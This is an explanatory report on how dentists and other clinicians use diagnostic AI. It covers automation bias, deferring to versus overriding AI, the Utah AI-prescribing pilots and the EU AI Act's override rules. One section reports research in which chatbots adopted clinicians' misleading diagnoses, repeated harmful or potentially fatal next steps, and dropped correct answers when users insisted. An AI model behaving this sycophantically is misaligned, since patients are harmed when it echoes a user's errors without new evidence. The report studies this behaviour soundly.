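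The participants without AI were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% of those who saw marks and 84.4% of those who read descriptions. These differences were not statistically significant, so the averages are not enough to support Yesil's claim that the software degraded performance. They give some reason to doubt that this AI helped much, though. People who are right nearly nine times in ten on their own have little room to improve, and the AI could lead them to change many answers that were already correct.

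When the AI was wrong about certain difficult teeth, students who saw its marks agreed with its mistakes significantly more often. This fits automation bias, but it could also be chance, because researchers who compare many teeth one by one are likely to find a difference on a few. Yesil writes that the students followed the marks blindly. They may equally have looked again, found the X-ray ambiguous and relied on the AI's marks to decide.

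Teachers who saw the marks finished the test less confident than students who saw them. Yesil suggests that the software clashed with the teachers' clinical intuition. If so, they reacted differently from the Amsterdam participants, whose confidence rose in every group. This may be because the Amsterdam software mostly differed from the dentists by leaving lesions unmarked, which is easy to mistake for agreement, whereas a wrong mark on a tooth that an experienced teacher believes is sound openly contradicts the teacher. The two studies also measured different things, since the Amsterdam researchers compared people with their own earlier ratings and the bone-loss researchers compared teachers with students.

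### Why AI helped early-career dentists in China

Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026) report encouraging results from three Chinese hospitals in *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*. Twelve dentists with no more than three years' experience looked for decay on 402 panoramic X-rays, which show all the teeth in one image. With AI, the share of decayed teeth they found rose from 67.4% to 82.4%. Specificity, the share of teeth without decay that they correctly identified, barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.4%. They also spent about 50 seconds on each X-ray instead of 65.

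All 12 dentists found more decay with AI, but the gains ranged from 5 to 37 percentage points. The dentist who gained most found only 37.8% of the decayed teeth alone and 75.2% with AI, close to the 79.2% that the software found by itself. That dentist may have adopted most of its marks. Another found 81.0% alone, slightly more than the software, and 87.3% with its help. This dentist seems to have kept most of their own finds and added some of the AI's, since simply moving closer to the software's answers would have lowered the share they found.

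The simplest explanation for the contrast with Amsterdam is that the software in China was better than its users at finding decay, while dentalXrai Pro was worse than the experienced dentists. In both places the readers moved towards the AI's sensitivity, so they found more lesions in China and fewer in Amsterdam. If so, the benefit of AI depends less on whether dentists are biased than on whether the AI or the dentist was more accurate to begin with.

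The reading procedure probably mattered too. Wu and colleagues let the dentists study each X-ray before switching on the AI's outlines, so the dentists could form an opinion and then check each outline against it. They could also switch the outlines off again to see the plain image. The dentists seem to have rejected some of the outlines. If they had accepted every one in addition to their own findings, and the AI's errors had fallen on different teeth from theirs, false alarms would have risen from 2.8% of healthy teeth to more than 4%. The actual rate stayed slightly below 3%.

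The dentists were also looking for different lesions. Wu and colleagues counted only decay that had passed through the enamel, whereas nearly two-thirds of the lesions in Amsterdam were confined to the enamel. A panoramic X-ray shows a couple of dozen teeth or more, and a hurried dentist can miss a fairly clear lesion by not looking at the right spot. If the AI marks that spot, the dentist can look there and confirm the lesion by eye. With a faint shadow in the enamel, the dentist may look straight at it and still be unsure, so whether the AI marks it can decide the dentist's answer.

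The Chinese study had the stronger design in one respect. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned each dentist to start with or without AI, so practice is unlikely to explain the gain. But they tested software they had developed themselves, and the paper lists a company, DeepCare, among its affiliations. Experts set the reference standard by reading the same panoramic X-rays, without bitewings or an examination of the patient. The results also apply only to inexperienced dentists, because the detailed comparison covers the 12 junior participants but not the three senior ones.

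### Evidence from other branches of medicine

#### Breast screening

None of the dental experiments recorded exactly how dentists responded each time the AI contradicted them. Researchers elsewhere in medicine have come closer. In a 2023 experiment that remains a standard reference on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

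Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81.3% and 24.8%, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap overstates the harm done by a wrong suggestion, because the right ones presumably helped, and a radiologist working alone would probably have scored in between. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of real products, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, but a poor guide to how often dentists make mistakes with a commercial product.

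Another breast-screening study, described by Sánchez, is more similar to the Amsterdam one because it tested what happens when an AI overlooks disease. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Only ten readers took part, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the change was in the same direction as the drop in Amsterdam, and its cause is easier to identify because the researchers looked separately at the cases the AI had missed.

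In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's wrong opinion could therefore mislead a dentist in the same way, at least if the dentist hears it before forming their own. Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough protection. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

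#### Radiographers who changed their answers

Researchers have to record a person's answer before showing the AI's to see who changes their mind and whether they should. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take medical X-rays. They looked for fractures and other abnormalities in arms and hands. They gave an answer, saw a coloured map of the areas the AI had relied on, and then saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

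After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases and the qualified radiographers in 19.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points among the students and 14.7 among the qualified radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among the students and 4.3 among the qualified radiographers. The qualified radiographers therefore seem to have been better at judging when to change their minds. However, the groups were small for this kind of comparison, and many people took part on their phones, which have poor screens for reading X-rays.

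In the same experiment, average trust in AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers. Nobody had told them which answers were correct, so they must have judged the AI by its explanations and by how often it disagreed with them. Losing trust was reasonable, since the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. But the participants were right only about 52% of the time before they saw its output, so many of the disagreements that lowered their trust may have come from their own mistakes. A dentist who never learns whether a disputed lesion was real could lose trust in a good tool in the same way.

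Doctors also sometimes fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that doctors with access to GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, which would fit algorithm aversion or anchoring on their own diagnosis. The doctors may also have written poor prompts. The trial did not test these explanations.

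### What dentists say they would do

Few dentists say they would defer to an AI. In autumn 2022, Jeong, Han and colleagues asked 96 dentists and 120 dental students whose judgment they would trust more if theirs and the AI's differed (*Perceptions and attitudes of dental students and dentists in South Korea*, 2024).

| Would trust more | Dentists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 64.6% | 49.2% |
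| Other dentists' opinions | 25.0% | 34.2% |
| The AI's judgment | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| The patient's choice | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Other AI programs' opinions | 1.0% | 0.8% |

More than three times as many dentists chose a colleague's opinion as chose the AI's. Doubt about AI's ability does not fully explain this. Of the 96 dentists, 24 agreed that AI could outperform skilled dentists at diagnosis, but only seven would trust its judgment over their own, so at least 17 thought AI could be better and still would not follow it. They may have meant that it could be better one day. They may also have been thinking about blame, since 76.0% of the dentists said that the dentist should be responsible when AI misdiagnoses.

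The question was hypothetical for most of these dentists. At the time, the largest group expected dental AI to reach the market in 8 to 11 years. By mid-2026, more than a fifth of the US dentists in the American Dental Association's survey were already using it to read images. Korean dentists might answer differently now, after using real products. Jeong and colleagues recruited dentists through two professional websites, so the sample may not represent dentists who don't use such sites.

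The survey question describes an open conflict, in which the dentist knows both answers and picks one. In Amsterdam, the marks were on the X-ray while the dentists were still making up their minds. This difference may explain why the survey seems to clash with the experiments, in which many people moved towards the AI. A dentist could sincerely intend never to follow an AI over their own judgment and still miss a lesion because the software had left it blank, since the dentist would not have noticed any conflict. No study has put the survey question to dentists and then tested the same people, so it is unknown how far their intentions predict their behaviour.

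For *Barriers and Enablers for Artificial Intelligence in Dental Diagnostics* (2021), Müller, Mertens and colleagues interviewed eight German dentists and five patients in 2020. Two of the dentists worried that AI would bias their own diagnoses, and four worried that dentists or their staff would come to rely on it too much. One described a dentist who looks only at the marked areas and then excuses a missed lesion by saying that the program had not shown it. The Amsterdam researchers gave a similar explanation for their own results six years later.

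One patient said that a dentist who does nothing about red marks on the screen will find it hard to argue, because patients regard the dentist's opinion as subjective and the software's as objective. A dentist might therefore go along with a mark without believing it. Experiments in which people read anonymous X-rays can't measure this pressure from patients, which could make dentists follow the AI more often in practice than in the tests.

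### When the dentist's opinion sways the AI

Dentists can also influence the AI when it is a chatbot, because it responds to whatever they type, which often includes the diagnosis they already have in mind. Software that reads X-rays has no access to the dentist's opinion, so that opinion can't affect its marks.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how an expert clinician's input changes AI models' answers on 61 difficult medical cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. None of the tests was specifically about dentistry. The researchers used eight models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all. Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the same description with the clinician's lists added and an instruction to do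 its own analysis. The share of runs in which at least three diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and for next steps it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Some of that extra agreement was useful. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, and the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often after seeing the list, though they may have partly copied it. When the researchers then gave the models a list without the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o, the most affected, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting did not drop at all. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

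The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue with the models' diagnoses. Some models changed their answers easily, and others kept theirs even when the clinician was right. A chatbot can therefore stop disagreeing with a dentist just because the dentist insisted, without any new evidence.

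When a chatbot agrees with a diagnosis the dentist has just typed in, that is weaker evidence than agreement from a system that reached the same answer separately. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was unsure helped them recover accuracy they had lost to misleading input. Dentists can avoid the problem by asking for the chatbot's answer before giving their own. The gum-disease study by Kızıltoprak and colleagues came closer to this arrangement, since the chatbots classified patients from written summaries of their measurements. They might do worse if the dentist began by writing that the patient probably has stage II disease.

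## The argument for following the AI when it is more accurate

A general dentist who is unsure about an odd shadow in a patient's jaw may send the X-ray to an oral radiologist. If the radiologist calls it a harmless variation, the dentist will normally accept that, even without seeing everything the radiologist sees. The argument for following AI extends this habit to software:

1. On a question of fact, a clinician should believe the most reliable source available.
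2. On some clinical questions, the most reliable source is an AI system.
3. On those questions, the clinician should therefore adopt the AI's answer.

The argument for deferring to a more accurate AI matters to a dentist who looks again at a spot the AI has marked, still sees nothing, and has to decide whether to believe the mark.

### A duty to follow, or a reasonable choice

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, defend a strong version of this argument. A general practitioner who can't interpret a scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in such scans, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. They argue that an AI system that outperforms the expert in these ways takes over the expert's role, and the clinician has an obligation to bring their verdict into line with the system's. They assume this superiority for the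 sake of argument and expect future systems to achieve it. The obligation holds only if other things are equal, so a patient's values can outweigh it.

Bjerring and Busch mainly worry that a doctor who meets this obligation to follow a more accurate AI may be unable to explain the decision to the patient. They imagine a patient, Mary, who has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer according to a neural network. The network ranks removing both breasts well above the hormone treatment she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but nobody can say why the network ranked them that way. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make a properly informed choice, and that following the AI conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together.

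Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can at least tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and what the results were. But a manufacturer could publish the same facts about an AI system, and some do. The patient still wouldn't know why the system gave this particular answer. That is a bigger problem for a prediction that a root canal treatment will fail than for a mark on a bitewing, where the dentist can show the patient the marked spot and say whether they see anything there.

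Grote and Berens (2020) consider a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm diagnose a skin disease differently and are about equally confident. As Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) explain in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Grote and Berens find it reasonable to defer to the algorithm here because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so its answer may carry more weight than one person's. Grote and Berens find this argument most convincing for a novice. They also warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that clinicians have no good way to check how far to trust a particular answer. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma themselves think the right response depends on the kind of disagreement.

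Equal confidence alone is no reason to prefer the dentist or the AI. If both are equally reliable, err independently and assign 80% probability to opposite answers, their opinions cancel out, and the best estimate of the probability of disease is its prevalence among similar patients. The case for following the AI then depends entirely on what it learned from the experts. This gives it an advantage when the training worked well, but dentalXrai Pro found only 55% of the lesions that the Amsterdam panel saw.

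#### Why the dentist's own reading still counts

Even if the AI is more reliable, a dentist who adopts its answer discards the evidence in their own reading. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes an alternative called the peer model, in which the clinician and the algorithm each give probabilities for the possible diagnoses. One way to combine the two sets of probabilities is to average them.

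In the earlier worked example, 10% of surfaces have decay. The chance of decay would be 86% based on the AI's mark alone and 3% based on the dentist's negative finding alone. Averaging the two gives 45% but ignores how accurate each source is. The odds formula accounts for accuracy and gives 65%. If the treatment threshold for drilling is 67%, a dentist who deferred completely to the AI would fill the tooth, while one who weighed both readings would not. The AI is still more likely to be right than wrong, which supports a weaker version of step 1, that the dentist should move their estimate a long way towards that of the more reliable source, but usually not all the way.

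### Does AI alone beat clinicians who use it?

The second step of the argument is a factual claim, best tested by comparing the accuracy of clinicians alone, clinicians with AI and AI alone. If AI alone does best, clinicians are losing accuracy by overriding it, but if clinicians with AI do best, their judgment is adding accuracy. Four of the experiments already described allow this comparison, two from general medicine and two from dentistry.

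| Participants and task | Measure | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 doctors, complex written cases (Goh and colleagues) | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 94 qualified and student radiographers, X-rays of arms and hands (Rainey and colleagues) | Correct answers | 52% | about 57% | 57% |
| 12 early-career dentists, decay on panoramic X-rays (Wu and colleagues) | Decayed teeth found | 67.4% | 82.4% | 79.2% |
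| 6 general dentists, decay on bitewings (Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues) | Correct surfaces, if 10% are decayed | 90.0% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| The same dentists | Correct surfaces, if 41% are decayed | 84% | 83% | 81% |

The radiographers' score with AI is a rough estimate based on the reported changes in their accuracy, and the bitewing figures combine the reported sensitivity and specificity.

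Goh and colleagues' trial supports the argument best. Doctors who had access to GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted its answers. Some of that gap may come from how they prompted it, and written cases give the AI a tidy summary that someone else has prepared. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so the gap between AI and unaided doctors on this kind of task has probably grown. The radiographers' AI, however, was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, so they would have done no better by following it every time than they did by weighing its advice.

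Neither dental study shows AI alone clearly beating dentists who use it. In the Chinese study, dentists with AI found slightly more of the decayed teeth than the software alone did, with almost no extra false alarms. Even with AI, one of the 12 dentists had a detection rate four percentage points below the software's and might have done better by deferring to it. On the Amsterdam study's figures, the software alone makes fewer errors than general dentists who use it when decay affects less than about 18% of surfaces, and more errors above that. Even at 10%, the software's lead is under one percentage point, and it would disappear if the software's true specificity were 0.96, the bottom of its confidence interval. This comparison also treats a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad, which they may not be.

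The evidence that AI can match specialists is stronger for gum disease. In a study by Kızıltoprak and colleagues, ChatGPT agreed with the final classification of patients more often than the two specialists had at first agreed with each other. But those same specialists made the final classification, and nobody tested how dentists would do with ChatGPT's help.

### When the dentist has evidence the AI lacks

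Most of these comparisons give the clinician and the AI the same material. In practice, decay software analyses one X-ray, whereas the dentist can also examine the patient and may know that they have had no new decay in ten years, or have recently started a drug that dries the mouth. If the dentist's evidence is better, the AI can be better at reading X-rays and still not be the most reliable source on whether this tooth is decayed.

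Bjerring and Busch cite a system built by De Fauw and colleagues (2018) that uses retinal scans to recommend how urgently to refer patients. It was wrong in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians could also use the patients' histories and notes. Bjerring and Busch set this problem aside by assuming that future AI will have more information than any human expert. That may become true of systems connected to the full dental record, but it is not true of a program that receives only a bitewing.

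Pozzi and colleagues add that patients' accounts of their experience of illness may occasionally not fit an AI system's categories. A patient might say that a tooth feels "wrong" on cold mornings but never hurts. A dentist or a chatbot could ask what that means, but image software cannot.

Clinicians can also overrate evidence that only they have. In the opening example, a dentist might dismiss the AI's mark because the patient has no pain, but early decay between teeth rarely hurts. Suppose that 95% of patients with such a lesion feel nothing, compared with 99% of those without one. The absence of pain multiplies the odds of decay by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so the 65% chance falls only to 64%. To bring it below 50%, the dentist would need evidence that is about half as common with decay as without it. A direct look at the surface might provide that, particularly if the question is whether there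 is a cavity. A general feeling that the patient has good teeth probably wouldn't, especially if the dentist has already allowed for it by assuming that decay is rare.

Clinicians with less information may have a stronger obligation to rely on the AI, as a reviewer of Bjerring and Busch's paper pointed out. A dentist who reads X-rays remotely for another practice, without examining the patient or seeing the notes, has little evidence beyond the X-rays to weigh against the findings of a program that reads them well.

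### Findings and treatment choices

An AI system that finds decay better than dentists may be worse than they are at choosing how to treat it. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a sensible measure of diagnoses but applies less well to treatment recommendations. Whether a filling is the right choice also depends on what the patient wants and can afford, so dentists who agree on all the facts can reasonably disagree about treatment.

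Defenders of deference can reply that treatment choices still depend on facts that an AI system might predict better than a dentist. If software could show, from data on thousands of similar patients, that a shallow lesion has a 20% chance of growing within two years, a dentist who guessed 60% would have good reason to accept the lower figure. The dentist and patient could then decide together whether a 20% risk is worth a filling. Bjerring and Busch likewise allow doctor and patient to look for another treatment when a recommendation aims only to eradicate a disease and conflicts with what the patient values.

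A dentist can follow the AI on the finding or the forecast without following it on the treatment. Many products make this easy because they only mark lesions. It is harder with a chatbot that goes straight to a treatment plan, because its answer mixes factual claims with unstated value judgments. In Mayer's test of 11 such systems, even the best one gave a potentially dangerous answer in one case out of 30.

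### Patients for whom the AI is worse

An AI system that is more accurate than dentists on average can still be less accurate for some patients. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts clinicians' mistakes, which vary from person to person, with AI mistakes, which affect whole subgroups wherever the same model is used. In an extreme case, the jaw-lesion model classified 71.1% of new cases correctly but recognised none of the tumours. If one dentist overlooks a patient's tumour, another may find it, but a second practice that runs the same software may repeat the error.

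Suppose the AI is right for 95% of all patients and the dentist for 90%, but for one group that makes up a tenth of patients, such as those with extensive metal restorations, the AI is right only 70% of the time.

- A dentist who never defers is right 90% of the time.
- A dentist who always defers is right 95% of the time.
- A dentist who defers except for patients in that subgroup is right about 97% of the time.

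If the AI does poorly on a subgroup of patients, the argument for following it therefore fails only for that subgroup, and there is reason to find out which patients those are. A dentist in this example who doesn't know would still do better on average by following the AI. But that average is misleading if the subgroup includes the most dangerous disease, because the harm from a few missed tumours can outweigh the benefit of many extra correct readings of small lesions.

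An AI's test results support a starting estimate for the next patient, provided that patient resembles the people in the test. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* argues that results from a test population allow no conclusion about an individual case. That seems too strong, because a dentist's own record and the success rate of every treatment a dentist offers also come from other patients. The paper also warns, more convincingly, that dentists who always get the AI's answer have fewer chances to build their own skill, and that without that skill they may stop noticing when the AI fails.

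### When following the AI is justified

The argument succeeds when the disagreement is about a fact and the AI has outperformed this dentist, or dentists with similar skills, on the same kind of image and patient. That comparison should use a reference standard better than an ordinary dentist's opinion. The dentist must also have no strong evidence that was unavailable to the AI, and no reason to think the patient belongs to a group it handles badly. Inexperienced dentists with good software probably come closest to meeting these conditions. One dentist in the Chinese study found 37.8% of the decayed teeth without help, less than half as many as the software found.

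Even then, believing the AI doesn't always mean acting as if it were certainly right. In the worked example, 31% of the surfaces that only the dentist flags are decayed. The AI is therefore probably right to leave such a surface unmarked, but the chance of decay is still well above the 10% threshold used earlier for monitoring. Surfaces that only the AI flags also pass that threshold, so a flag from either one can be enough to justify cheap, reversible steps.

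### Utah's prescribing pilots

A pilot in the US state of Utah goes further than asking clinicians to defer to the AI. Nolla Health's app has been prescribing acne treatments since October 2026, and after the first stage no doctor assesses the case before the patient gets the prescription. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, then receive a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later. They can message a physician at any time. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

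Human review loosens in stages. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription. In the second, which covers up to 500, they review decisions afterwards, and in the third they check only a sample. Accounts conflict on the details. ABC News reports that, according to the company, two physicians independently approve each first-stage prescription, a physician reviews every second-stage case at least weekly, and the third-stage sample is 10% a month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

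To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. Such agreement can show that an AI system prescribes much as doctors do, but not that it prescribes better, because a better answer than the doctor's would count as a disagreement. The case for the pilot therefore rests more on access than on superior accuracy. The company promises treatment from $4.99 a month, without a wait for an appointment, for a condition it describes as low-risk.

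The safety targets are also less strict than they sound. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, although the separate review of side effects might catch some of them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months but specifies that this is not an endorsement of the system. Doctors have resisted an earlier pilot in the state, in which the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs since January 2026. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients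 in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Utah gives AI much less authority in its dental pilot. Dentacor sends dental hygienists to homeless shelters and recovery programmes, where many people have gone years without treatment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor*, the hygienists may use AI to help diagnose certain conditions from X-rays and carry out a limited set of procedures. The hygienist and the AI must both confirm a diagnosis, and any disagreement goes to a dentist. The AI's agreement can therefore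 replace a dentist's, but the AI can't overrule the hygienist.

This rule guards well against needless treatment, provided the hygienist and the AI don't tend to make the same mistakes. It is less useful for catching lesions that both miss, because only disagreements go to a dentist. If hygienists read X-rays about as well as the Amsterdam dentists, and 41% of surfaces were decayed, about 9% of the surfaces that neither the hygienist nor the AI flagged would have decay.

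## The dentist's right to override and the reasons that justify it

A dentist who rechecks a spot the AI has marked and still disagrees can nearly always override the AI. Laws and professional guidance on medical AI protect the clinician's power to override, but they offer very little help in deciding when to use it.

### What the rules allow

The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The systems must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not warn about the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice. It mainly places duties on the manufacturer,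 so it does not by itself settle what happens when a practice owner tells an employed dentist to follow the software.

Article 14 does not yet apply to dental software. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The article will probably cover software that reads dental X-rays from then, if the law stays as it is. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. Pearl's Second Opinion appears to meet both, since it is a Class IIa medical device and the French certification body GMED assessed it (Barbella, 2023). A general chatbot would probably fail the first condition,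 because its maker does not sell it for diagnosing patients.

The law may change. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that in December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device rules that would free AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Article 14 is one of those requirements, although the Commission could bring some of them back later. Lawmakers turned down a similar change in May 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the device reform in December. The result will make little immediate difference to a dentist looking at a bitewing, who can ignore an outline on a screen whatever the law requires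 of its maker, but it matters more for software that acts without waiting for a clinician.

Professional guidance also supports the clinician's ability to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, which calls for assurance that "a clinician can override decisions made by AI systems". They also quote American Medical Association policy from 2024, which calls for medical decisions, with few exceptions, to involve a human "capable of intervening or overriding the output of an AI model".

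US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, which is why dental X-ray products go through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The requirement for a reviewable basis is still useful for dentists, because they have little chance of finding a good reason to reject a recommendation if they can't inspect its basis.

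None of these rules specifies when a dentist should override the AI. *FUTURE-AI*, a 2025 international guideline that Pozzi and colleagues also quote, comes closest. It calls for ways "to overrule the AI predictions when necessary" but leaves the user to decide what is necessary. That permission covers both a dentist who dismisses every mark to save time and one who dismisses a single mark after taking another X-ray.

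### Should overriding be unconditional?

Pozzi and colleagues object that such broad permission lets clinicians give up the benefits of a reliable tool for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as algorithm aversion. In the earlier example with 10% decay, a dentist who overrode all 237 marks that only the AI made would avoid 83 false alarms but miss 154 real lesions.

Documented harm from overriding is harder to find. Pozzi and colleagues use an example from Alton Towers, an English theme park, where in 2015 a human overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They acknowledge a lack of similar records for medical AI and think researchers have neglected the problem. One rollercoaster accident can't show how often overriding does harm in a clinic. In dentistry such harm would also be easy to overlook, because a lesion that grows after an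 override looks like any other lesion found late.

The usual argument for letting dentists override an AI is that someone must answer to the patient, and software can't. A patient who asks why a dentist drilled a tooth deserves more than "the computer marked it". This is a good objection to blind deference, but it also limits overriding. Pozzi and colleagues describe answerability as being able to reconstruct the reasons for a decision. If a dentist dismisses the AI's mark and the lesion grows for two years, the patient can fairly ask for the dentist's reasons, and the legal right to dismiss the mark isn't one. The need to answer to patients therefore supports a right to override for reasons the dentist can explain.

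A dentist can also take part of the AI's advice. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs. After considering the recommendation, the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners. In a dental version, the AI suggests a filling, the dentist had planned to do nothing, and the dentist decides on fluoride and another bitewing in six months. Such a compromise makes sense only when it is a good treatment in its own right, which a shallow filling in a healthy tooth is not, because the drilling is unnecessary.

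The lung example also shows that two cautious recommendations can conflict, since the AI's is meant to prevent another clot and the doctor's to prevent bleeding. Software set to catch nearly all decay and a dentist reluctant to drill may disagree in the same way. More evidence about the tooth helps with such a disagreement only if it changes the estimate of one of the risks.

### What accountability can justify

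The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend human authority while accepting that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. Their argument appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises it. Guidelines and trials reflect the patients researchers studied, but many real patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals, so departing from the "technically correct answer" is often good medicine. The clinician's lasting role, in their view, is to decide with the patient which risks to accept and then to answer for the result.

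A patient's circumstances can be a strong reason to override a treatment plan. Suppose an AI suggests filling a molar with decay in the outer dentine, but the patient is 86, has dementia and can't tolerate the drill without sedation. The dentist may agree that the decay is there and that most patients would benefit from a filling, yet choose fluoride and regular checks because sedation is a bigger risk for this person than leaving the decay unfilled.

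The argument is much weaker as a justification for overriding a finding. Whether decay has reached the dentine doesn't depend on the patient's goals, and being responsible for the outcome doesn't help a dentist see a faint shadow. A patient's circumstances can be evidence about a finding, but then that evidence justifies the override, and would justify it equally well if nobody were accountable.

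Some findings contain a decision about risk, because a developer chose the score at which the software draws an outline. A dentist might accept that a spot has a 30% chance of being decayed and still object to a label that reads "decay". The dentist is then rejecting the developer's cut-off, and Parsons and Rodman's argument applies because the right cut-off depends on what treatment would follow. They also write that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it. A dentist can't reason about drilling without some view of how likely decay is, so accountability requires the dentist to examine the AI's finding, but it gives no extra reason to think the finding is wrong.

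Parsons and Rodman also suggest that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from a system with nothing to lose. That seems right, but the difference is not always an improvement, and a commentary isn't enough to show whether it is. A dentist who fears a complaint may fill a doubtful tooth because untreated decay is easier to criticise. A dentist who earns a fee for each filling also has a financial reason to treat. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in US primary care. When insurers pay for each service, overriding an AI's advice to start a heart drug and referring the patient to a cardiologist brings in more billable visits.

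### How strong a reason has to be

A reason for overriding a finding should make the AI's answer less likely to be true. Its strength depends on how much more often a dentist would come across that reason when the AI's mark is wrong than when it is right. If R stands for that ratio, then:

odds that the mark is right, given the reason = odds beforehand ÷ R

In the 10% example, a mark that only the AI makes is right 65% of the time, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. Any reason with an R above 1.9 therefore makes the mark more likely wrong than right. The R needed rises quickly as marks become more reliable.

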